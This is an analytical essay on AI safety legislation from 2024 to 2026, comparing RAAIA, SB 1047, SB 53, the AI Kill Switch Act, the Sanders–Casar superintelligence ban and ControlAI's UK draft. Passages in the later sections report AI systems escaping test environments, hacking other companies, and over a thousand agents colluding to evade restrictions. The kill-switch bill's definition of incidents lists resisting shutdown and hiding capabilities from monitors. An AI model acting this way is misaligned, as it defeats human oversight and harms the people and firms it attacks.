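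In this case, though, the manifesto went further than the bill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had already called in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* for an end to all large training runs, including those by governments. If a country that had not joined an agreement to stop them built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". RAAIA would have let companies with permits go on training frontier systems. Chilson mentions the airstrikes several paragraphs before he turns to the bills, but omits the condition Yudkowsky attached to them. Readers could thus already see how far the most radical people would go before they read a draft law. RAAIA showed how a less radical group would use the ordinary powers of the American government.

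Mowshowitz defended RAAIA in two ways that are hard to combine. First, he argued that model bills customarily ask for a lot. He thought CAIP had set civil liability about as high as it sanely could, suggested a compromise, and added that this "is the way of model bills". Second, he argued that CAIP had written the bill with great care. The longer he studied it, the more he saw people "choosing very carefully to do a specific thing". He also showed the text to an acquaintance who works on political causes unrelated to AI, who found it very professionally drafted and called it "a very good v1". The acquaintance mainly objected that the bill created a new agency when an existing one could do the work.

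CAIP may have worded some parts of the bill carefully and asked for more than it expected to get in others. Chilson can fairly use the first kind of provision as evidence of CAIP's goals, but not the second. Mowshowitz treats the thresholds and the extent of liability as negotiable, and the permits, the agency's wide discretion and the emergency powers as the bill's core ideas. Chilson objects mostly to the core ideas, so the custom of asking for too much does little to answer him.

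Mowshowitz also conceded one of Chilson's main points, writing that Chilson had "a strong point" about the 20% rule for reissuing regulations that Congress had rejected, and that CAIP should remove it. The rule is good evidence about CAIP, since no custom required it, but one of the bill's most prominent defenders wanted it removed, so it is poor evidence about the wider movement.

Both a critic and a supporter of the bill disagreed with Chilson. According to Mowshowitz, a critic named Jeremiah Johnson dismissed the bill as incompetent. If Johnson was right, Chilson's inference would be weaker, because a careless text is a poor guide to what its drafters wanted. Jules Robins, who read the bill after Mowshowitz asked for volunteers, said that it would be "a huge win" but would have gone further than CAIP in some respects. Robins found some penalties too light and would have removed some of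 the checks on officials, but also saw a risk of overreach.

### Shared money and shared ideas

CAIP had ties to effective altruism. Green-Lowe wrote in his 2025 appeal for donations that he had been an effective altruist for 15 years, and one member of CAIP's policy team had previously worked for the Center for AI Safety. The three members of its government relations staff, by contrast, had each spent at least a decade working on Capitol Hill.

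Ben Landau-Taylor, another critic, also treats these groups as a single coalition in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He lists the Center for AI Safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Pause AI among its lobbyists and activists. He traces much of its funding to Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that he says directed about $15 million to small AI policy organisations in 2024. He writes that most of the coalition considers a forced halt to AI research desirable but impractical. He cites no survey for this, but Green-Lowe described his own view of a global moratorium in similar terms.

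Landau-Taylor's history also shows why a shared funder is weak evidence of a shared policy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, has also given money to CAIP, according to a commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal. If a shared funder proved a shared aim, CAIP would have had the same aims as the companies it wanted to regulate.

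The groups shared ideas as well as money. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, opens by noting that people had already suggested a comprehensive regime for tracking and licensing frontier models and important hardware. It then examines how much of this the government could do under existing laws such as the Defense Production Act. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) linked RAAIA to part of Gladstone AI's action plan. A critic would have been right to say that licensing had support outside CAIP, but it does not follow that the other supporters wanted 25-year sentences or the 20% rule.

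Several groups put their effort into bills other than RAAIA. Future of Life Institute (2024) compared two proposals in Congress for a federal AI institute, though this does not mean it endorsed either. Green-Lowe reports that ARI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had focused more on moderate measures, such as funding for voluntary standards and for computers that academics could use to test AI systems. He describes CAIP as one of very few organisations "able and willing to openly advocate" for mandatory safety standards.

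Chilson could reply that the others were willing to support such standards, but not openly. A comment under Green-Lowe's appeal supports this. The commenter complained of a tendency in AI safety lobbying "to never say what we actually mean" to get into the right rooms. This is only one person's opinion, but it bears on Chilson's argument more directly than a list of donors does, because it is about what people want and conceal.

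ARI's later plan, *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* (2026), gives a better idea of what a moderate group would ask for in public. Like RAAIA, it proposes binding federal safety standards and emergency authority held in reserve. But courts would promptly review any use of that authority, and the plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. CAIP had tried to limit what courts and Congress could do to the agency. So two groups that critics place in the same camp agreed on mandatory rules but disagreed about some of the features that alarmed Chilson most.

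### CAIP's failure to raise money

If RAAIA had stated the settled goal of a movement with hundreds of millions of dollars, CAIP should have had little trouble raising the $1.6 million that Green-Lowe gave as its minimum annual budget. That is less than 1% of $200 million, and about 11% of what Landau-Taylor says Open Philanthropy directed to small AI policy groups in 2024.

Yet in May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. Green-Lowe named eight funders who had turned CAIP down or not replied, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI. The year before, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He estimated that recruiting an employee then took about 80 hours, while raising that person's salary for a year took about one hour.

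The funders gave Green-Lowe no specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said they had more promising uses for their money, others said politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and others said third parties had advised them against CAIP. None of these reasons was an objection to permits or prison terms, though the unnamed third parties may have been thinking of the bill.

People who commented on the appeal suggested other explanations. One, who works in government relations, thought that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. (Chilson's article made the same kind of link.) This commenter did not know whether the coverage had affected CAIP's funders. Another, who was also unsure, pointed out that many large funders have investments in AI companies, or are close to people who do, and might hesitate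 to pay for anything that slowed AI down.

The timing also makes it less likely that donors left because CAIP's proposals were too severe. They gave generously in 2024, when CAIP published its harsher bill, and withdrew around the time it was preparing a milder one, although a bad reputation can take a year to spread. MIRI is very unlikely to have refused because it found CAIP too strict, since MIRI wanted a worldwide halt.

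CAIP's failure to get funding is therefore weak evidence of what funders wanted, because a donor who agreed with every word of RAAIA might still have refused if Congress seemed hopeless or CAIP seemed ineffective. It is better evidence of their priorities, since it shows that by 2025 the movement's main donors did not treat funding CAIP's legislation as essential. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the legislation was their settled goal. The list of refusals comes from the person who asked for the money, but he had little reason to exaggerate how many funders had lost confidence in him.

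### SB 1047 and RAAIA, clause by clause

Chilson's third premise is the easiest to check because it concerns the text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) records that legislators amended the bill ten times before passing it in late August 2024. Chilson wrote while they were still working on it, so the table includes both a spring version and the August version. The spring version is based mostly on Mowshowitz's May description in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, and the August version on the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

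| Question | RAAIA | SB 1047, spring 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models face the main duties? | Those with a dangerous capability, or at or near the frontier | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or expected to perform as well | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million |
| Who decides whether to release a model? | Three "AI judges" at a federal agency | The developer, following its own safety plan and official guidance | The developer, which must take reasonable care and hire an auditor |
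| Who enforces the rules? | The new agency and the criminal courts | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, through civil lawsuits |
| Can anyone go to prison? | Yes, for up to 25 years | Only for intentionally lying to the state in writing | No |
| What happens to open models? | They would fail most of the tests for deployment | The developer must be able to shut down only the copies it controls | The same |
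| What must chip owners or cloud companies do? | Register individual chips | Build a "kill switch", according to Reason | Check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model |
| Are there emergency powers? | Yes, for the president and the administrator | For the governor, according to Reason | None in the summary |

SB 1047 and RAAIA both use computing power to decide which models to cover, and both address biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that act on their own. But SB 1047 starts at 10²⁶ operations, 100 times as many as RAAIA's medium tier. If 10²⁴ operations cost about $1.4 million, 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million. Mowshowitz estimated that no model available in May 2024 would have qualified under SB 1047.

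The largest difference is who makes the decision. Under RAAIA, a company could not train a high-concern system until officials had approved it. Under SB 1047, the company would write its own safety plan, decide whether the model was safe enough, and answer in court if it had acted unreasonably.

Chilson wrote that SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, a new office in California's technology department, could impose conditions on a research proposal or block it. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill with some changes, responded to similar claims from other critics by saying that the division could neither enforce rules nor stop a release. A staff analysis for the California State Assembly supports him on enforcement, stating that the attorney general would enforce the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists reviewing developers' annual reports among the division's duties.

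Chilson was partly right on two other points. He said the division would set the threshold for which models the bill covered, and amendments proposed in the Assembly would have let it update the definition from 2027. He also said it would decide what "reasonable" meant. Courts normally decide that, but the spring version required developers to follow the division's guidance, so the division would have had some influence on the meaning. By August, legislators had given these duties to an existing agency. Its safety guidance would be voluntary, but it could still issue binding rules for audits.

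Chilson's complaint that developers would have to prove a negative is an exaggeration. The spring version required "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities or could not use them. The August version required reasonable care, a duty everyone already has under the law.

SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer, so a nervous company might have abandoned a model that no official had objected to. Chilson reasonably predicts that the bill would discourage some development, but he adds that this is "perhaps the point". Drafters can foresee an effect without wanting it. People who require fire exits, for example, know that the requirement will make some buildings too expensive to build, but their aim is to protect the occupants.

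The premise is also weak because Chilson treats RAAIA's harsh wording as a sign of candour and SB 1047's "deceptively milder" wording as a disguise. If both count as evidence of authoritarian aims, no bill could be evidence of moderate ones. He could avoid this problem by showing that the milder clauses work like the harsher ones, but most do not. The comparison instead suggests that two organisations with overlapping networks were asking for quite different laws. Chilson's evidence supports a conclusion about CAIP, but he needed SB 1047 to extend that conclusion to a faction.

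### CAIP's reply

CAIP replied on 8 July in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (Green-Lowe, 2024), which called the article "deeply misleading" and disputed three facts. The clauses that Mowshowitz quotes or summarises settle one of these disputes and help settle another.

The first dispute was about weather forecasting. Chilson had named it as something the agency would govern, and Green-Lowe replied that RAAIA "explicitly exempts" such systems. RAAIA did not exempt them, but only let them use the short fast-track form. Chilson was therefore right on this point, but did not mention how light the burden would be.

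Green-Lowe also denied that open-source projects would have to track their users. He pointed out that they would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point addresses tracking. The bill directed the agency to consider whether developers knew their customers' real identities and could trace how people used a system. These were factors in a score and applied only to high-concern systems, so Chilson was wrong to describe a rule for open-source projects in general. He was closer to the truth than Green-Lowe about the most capable open models, since by Mowshowitz's count they would completely fail five of the eight deployment considerations.

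The third dispute was over how long the administrator could shut down the industry without the president's approval. Chilson said six months, while Green-Lowe said the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Mowshowitz's review covers the president's powers but not this time limit, so it does not settle the dispute. Chilson's six months may have been the maximum with approval, in which case he was wrong that the administrator could act alone for that long.

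Chilson took RAAIA as a sincere statement of what CAIP wanted. Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, disputed the details but confirmed this. He wrote, "It's crucial that Congress swiftly passes RAAIA", rather than calling the bill a discussion document or a plan for a future crisis.

### Later critics and MIRI's book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and that governments must stop its development. In a January 2026 review for Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson listed the book's proposals, including a ban on owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight and a coalition willing to destroy rogue data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. He called this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism".

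This time he wrote that "few publicly endorse Yudkowsky's most extreme proposals", and that Yudkowsky's influence lay in shaping the debate. He did not attribute the proposals to a movement. This claim is more careful than the one he made in 2024, and it is easier to support because someone can be influenced by a prediction of extinction without wanting airstrikes. He also did not have to infer what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted, since they said so. The review does not discuss the example agreement that MIRI had published two months earlier, although a detailed legal text from the movement's most radical organisation would have supported his 2024 argument well.

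Most of the review is about whether the book is right. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Chilson objects that the two abilities are separate, since an economist can understand a market without directing it, and that the definition assumes the danger the book is supposed to prove. The merits of this argument don't depend on whether MIRI proposed a law.

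Other critics inferred motives without using a bill. Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group opposed to AI regulation, based his From the New World piece *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* on a 2023 research paper about regulating frontier AI. He sums up the paper with a line that calls freedom "the enemy", but the line is his own caricature, despite the quotation marks around it. Landau-Taylor saw no good reason to think that delaying AI would make it safer, and remarked that delay would make sense for people who planned to take power themselves. But people can also support a bad strategy because they believe in it. Critics who reach the same conclusion from a bill, an academic paper and a strategic mistake may be relying less on the evidence than on what they already thought of the people involved.

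### Objections that do not depend on motive

Several of the best objections to these bills don't depend on what their drafters secretly want. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called RAAIA an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need government permission before publishing something. Mowshowitz complained that Duffield's side calls every bill unconstitutional. That may be a reason to discount the warning, but only a legal argument could refute it, and that argument would not involve CAIP's intentions.

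Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, mixed the two kinds of objection. He summarised the severability clause as saying that AI is "too scary to follow the constitution". The clause did ask courts to rewrite invalid provisions, so the objection to giving judges this task has a basis in the text. But the rewritten provisions were to reduce risks only "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution", so the text does not support the suggestion that CAIP wanted to ignore the Constitution.

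Chilson does something similar in a single sentence about RAAIA's funding. An agency funded by the fines and fees it collects has a reason to collect more of them, and Congress loses some control over its budget. Those are sound objections whoever wrote the bill. He then says that the arrangement demonstrates its backers' "disdain for democratic checks and balances". Congress itself has set up agencies that run on fees, such as the Patent and Trademark Office, so the arrangement doesn't demonstrate disdain for those checks.

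The two approaches appeared again in autumn 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, notes that Sanders wanted to restrict AI but had also proposed funding public programmes from AI companies' profits. Because the restrictions would reduce those profits, it says one "could be forgiven" for thinking the true purpose was government control. But governments also tax cigarettes while restricting smoking, and few people conclude that they want to run the tobacco industry. Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the largest AI companies is more direct evidence that he wanted control than any contradiction between his bills, but it isn't evidence about the aims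 of AI safety organisations.

Thierer and Thielman add that "regardless" of its purpose, the bill would greatly expand government power. Del Schlangen argues only about the bill's effects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. In their press release, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that, by their description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. Legislators can vote on whether that is a good idea if the sponsors intended it, but someone needs to rewrite the definition if they did not.

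## What became of the drafted measures, 2024–2026

If the 2024 drafts stated settled goals, AI safety groups should have kept pressing for the same measures. Four parts of RAAIA are easy to trace through later bills: licensing, emergency shutdown powers, prison terms and a new federal agency. CAIP had almost run out of money by May 2025, so checking whether the groups kept pressing for these measures depends mainly on what other groups did.

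A group may support a weaker law without giving up on a stronger one, as campaigners for same-sex marriage did in Vermont. In 2025 congressional staff would discuss audits but not a pause, so a group with stricter aims had good reason to keep quiet about them. In the summer of 2026 several companies lost control of AI systems, and politicians of both parties proposed new powers. Groups then had less reason to hide what they wanted, so their requests from those months are better evidence of their aims.

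### Two state laws about disclosure

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower bill by the same senator, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns.

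SB 53 contains none of the four measures. Developers don't need permission to train or release a model, and the state cannot order them to shut one down. The penalty is a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation, and incident reports go to an existing emergency office.

Two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53 along with an economic justice organisation. Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled. SB 53 doesn't require this. Encode was evidently willing to accept a law without the requirement, though it may still have wanted the requirement.

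New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The office cannot refuse a company permission to release a model. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) supported the act.

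The final texts are poor evidence of what these groups wanted, because both governors had insisted on something mild. The earlier versions are better evidence. SB 1047 as it passed, and RAISE as the legislature first approved it, both went further than a governor would accept, but neither included permits or prison terms. If their backers had been aiming for RAAIA's system, they left out its most distinctive parts even from these stronger versions.

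### The restriction on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing export controls to stop Anthropic from freely offering two new frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates the action to 12 June. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office said the models were so good at hacking that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) instead describes a temporary block on access.

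The Commerce Department's action resembled licensing, since Anthropic had finished the models and still needed the government's consent to offer them freely. But the department acted against particular products after they existed, while a licensing system applies to every developer and tells them in advance what they have to show. RAAIA's permit system, which Chilson called authoritarian, would have done this and also given developers a right of appeal to the courts. The department's improvised power was harsher in that last respect, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

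Officials in an administration that had argued against heavy restrictions on AI made this decision, so it is not evidence of what AI safety groups want. It shows that people who become worried enough about a particular model can turn to a power like RAAIA's without sharing the outlook behind it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

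The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add one section to the Homeland Security Act. It would cover systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, provided the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually, so the scope could grow or shrink without another vote in Congress.

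Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would report any "covered incident" within 15 days. If the department decided an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

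Lieu's office described this as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the definition of an incident is wider. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. The other three, which require no damage, are interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding a capability or action from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. An official could in theory act on quite minor misbehaviour, but the response would have to be proportionate.

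The bill may not cover the breach that made it newsworthy, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. A court might accept this, but the bill also excludes other structured testing without defining it.

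The bill includes only one of the four measures, emergency shutdown. It requires no permits, creates no crimes and gives the work to an existing department. However, a company that only just met the revenue test, earning about $1.4 million a day from its system, could be fined $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

Five AI safety or AI policy groups supported the bill: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. These groups disagree on much else. ARI has generally favoured moderate measures, while ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, called the bill "a great step in the right direction" but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety did not appear among the supporters, but this does not indicate opposition, because sponsors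 usually print only statements they have requested.

Lieu and Moran did not credit any outside group with writing the text. Its footer is the kind the House's drafting office uses, but that office's lawyers write up other people's ideas. The bill refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which may echo *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy about how developers should respond when a released model proves dangerous. If the bill's ideas came from an AI safety group, that institute is a likelier source than CAIP.

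At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu as their caucus chair, and he wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended in early January. If Congress does not pass it by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

He may also face competition from the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House proposal for licensed private verifiers. The proposal grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan published an outline of a revised version in November, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text had followed.

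### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest of any proposal to containing all four measures. Two progressive politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, announced it on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists its main parts as a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI, a new cabinet department and penalties for anyone who evades the rules. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

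*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. By the rough estimate used for RAAIA's threshold, that much computing would cost about $14 million, around a seventieth of the spending at which CAIP's 2025 bill would have applied.

The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. This is a full licensing system, and it is closer to RAAIA than anything else in Congress.

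CAIP's Green-Lowe wanted an agency to prepare before any moratorium began, but the Sanders–Casar bill would start the pause before the department that would be its main enforcer existed. The pause would also have no fixed end date, so delays by Congress in funding the department, or by the president in staffing it, could prolong the pause without anyone deciding to.

Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking only for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Critics can now point to identifiable people who work on frontier AI and publicly back a text with prison terms, which they could not do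 with RAAIA.

The Alliance for Secure AI did not support Sanders and Casar's proposal. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had endorsed the kill switch bill two months earlier, so he was willing to support some new federal power over AI companies. In his statement, he did not say which provision he objected to.

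MIRI and ControlAI both want to prevent superintelligence, and the bill's central ban would serve that aim, but this doesn't mean they endorse the bill. They might object to its definitions, its sponsors or its reliance on a single country. Sanders and Casar did not credit an outside group with drafting the bill.

Opposition from outside the movement came with fewer caveats. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), Daniel Castro, the president of a technology think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical and economic benefits.

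The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and the Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. By early December, neither this bill nor the AI Kill Switch Act had become law.

### ControlAI's bills in Britain

ControlAI is the clearest case of an AI safety group that kept returning to a severe measure. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote the 2023 compute-cap treaty.

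In Britain, the group began with an amendment to a government cyber security bill, which MPs from several parties proposed on 18 March 2026. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted the amendment with the group's input. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs supported it.

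The next proposal, ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, was a ban. It states that the group drafted the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI expected sympathetic lawmakers to introduce the bill, and Sobel did so on 8 September 2026. This is a model bill in the ordinary sense, and no one has to infer its origin from similar wording.

Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system would count as superintelligence if it could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. People who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would normally have to order the destruction of the model and the equipment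 used to build it.

The offences extend well beyond building a finished superintelligence. Intentionally working to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with little human direction would also be a crime, with the same maximum sentence. The crime of facilitating superintelligence would include work designed to make a system materially better at independently hacking computers, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology. Neither the work's benefits nor a developer's compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. An engineer training a model to find security flaws on its own could therefore risk a life sentence, even if the purpose was to fix the flaws. The maximum sentence under RAAIA was 25 years.

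The draft would also let the government require large suppliers of AI computing power to keep a register of their customers, which resembles RAAIA's registry of chips. Ministers would have to publish their reasoning for the precautions they imposed on developers and review it at least every six months. Like RAAIA, the draft has faulty cross-references. One clause sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9), and section 13(7) is about reviewing the ministers' reasoning.

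Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government refused. Sobel had introduced the bill under a procedure that gives a backbench MP a short speech in favour of a new law, and its next debate was set for 13 November. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

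So the bill has the main feature of a messaging bill, but its contents are serious. ControlAI hired help to make the offences workable, and Miotti has sought to stop superintelligence since 2023. The group presents national bans as a first step towards an international agreement, and in the United States it backed the kill switch bill as another step. Its aim is settled, but its approach has changed from a cap on computing power to a criminal law based largely on what systems can do.

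### The later texts beside RAAIA

The table compares RAAIA with the later laws and bills. SB 53 and RAISE are the only two that have passed.

| Measure | RAAIA, April 2024 | SB 53 and RAISE, 2025 | AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | ControlAI's UK draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | None | None | A charter and approval before deployment, after the pause | None, but a ban on superintelligence and on automating AI research |
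| Emergency shutdown | Officials could suspend permits, seize weights or halt frontier AI | None | Officials could order a company to shut down a system after an incident | An immediate pause on advanced AI | In a separate amendment on data centres |
| Prison terms | Up to 25 years | None | None | Up to 20 years | Up to life |
| New agency | A federal agency for frontier AI | An office inside a New York department | None | A cabinet department | Ministers would have the main duties |
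| Starting point | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | $100 million of computing power | 10²⁵ operations for the pause | What the system can do |

The table's columns have different authors, which counts against reading them as one movement's changing strategy. CAIP wrote the first, members of Congress introduced the two federal bills of 2026, and only the last column comes from a safety group that acknowledges drafting it. A critic could still say that the movement published its real programme in 2024, settled for disclosure laws when it had to, and brought the programme back once the public was frightened, and the rows do fit that story.

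### Why resemblance does not prove descent

Two bills can share a measure because one copied the other, both copied something else, or their drafters faced the same problem. Licences, recalls and prosecutions are standard tools for dangerous products, and a legislator who had never heard of RAAIA would probably think of them. Casar defended mandatory rules by saying that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry".

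Some details of the Sanders–Casar bill probably came from sources other than RAAIA. Its sponsors compare the 20-year sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If Sanders's staff had worked from RAAIA, some of its odder provisions would probably have survived, such as the AI judges or the 20% rule for reissued regulations, but the summary includes none of them.

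The containment failures of mid-2026 are another possible cause. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gave them as the reason for the bill. It cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked other companies. It also described more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. Anyone who believed this account had a reason to want a shutdown power, regardless of what CAIP had written two years before.

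The failures cannot explain all of these measures, because some came first. Sobel proposed the shutdown amendment in March. That month, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, which Sanders's office called "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The text of Lieu's kill switch bill is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure and about a day before Hugging Face reported the breach. The breach therefore cannot have inspired the bill, although the action against Anthropic in June could have.

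The failures explain the timing and severity of the autumn proposals better than they explain where the ideas came from. In less than six months, Sanders went from proposing a moratorium on data centres to proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, with prison terms. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that he announced the ban on the same day that OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Rapid progress in AI may have alarmed him as much as any accident did.

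Some groups changed their positions. ARI concentrated on voluntary standards and research funding in 2024, and in 2026 it supported a federal power to shut systems down. That endorsement fits two accounts equally well. Critics can argue that ARI had wanted this power all along and was waiting for a chance to say so, but it may also have been sincere in 2024 and changed its mind after watching AI systems break into other companies' computers. Private documents from 2024 might show which account is right.

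Industry leaders had also changed their public positions. By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were all calling for more government oversight. If their change can reflect new circumstances, so can an advocacy group's.

### Which measures the groups kept asking for

Emergency shutdown supports the critics' case more than any other measure. It was in both of CAIP's bills, and in 2026 groups that had kept their distance from RAAIA supported it. SB 1047 had required a technical ability to shut models down, SB 53 left it out, and the duty returned in the kill switch bill as soon as Congress seemed ready to discuss it. A movement that had put an aim aside for tactical reasons would behave this way. A critic would have been right to say in 2024 that AI safety groups broadly wanted the government to be able to switch off a dangerous system.

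However, critics had warned about a broader power in RAAIA, which would have let officials halt frontier AI development across the whole industry. The AI Kill Switch Act would let them act against one company after an incident. Support for the Act also extends beyond the movement. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring this kind of shutdown ability. Even if the question's wording inflated that figure, supporting such a requirement does little to distinguish an AI safety group from the rest of the public.

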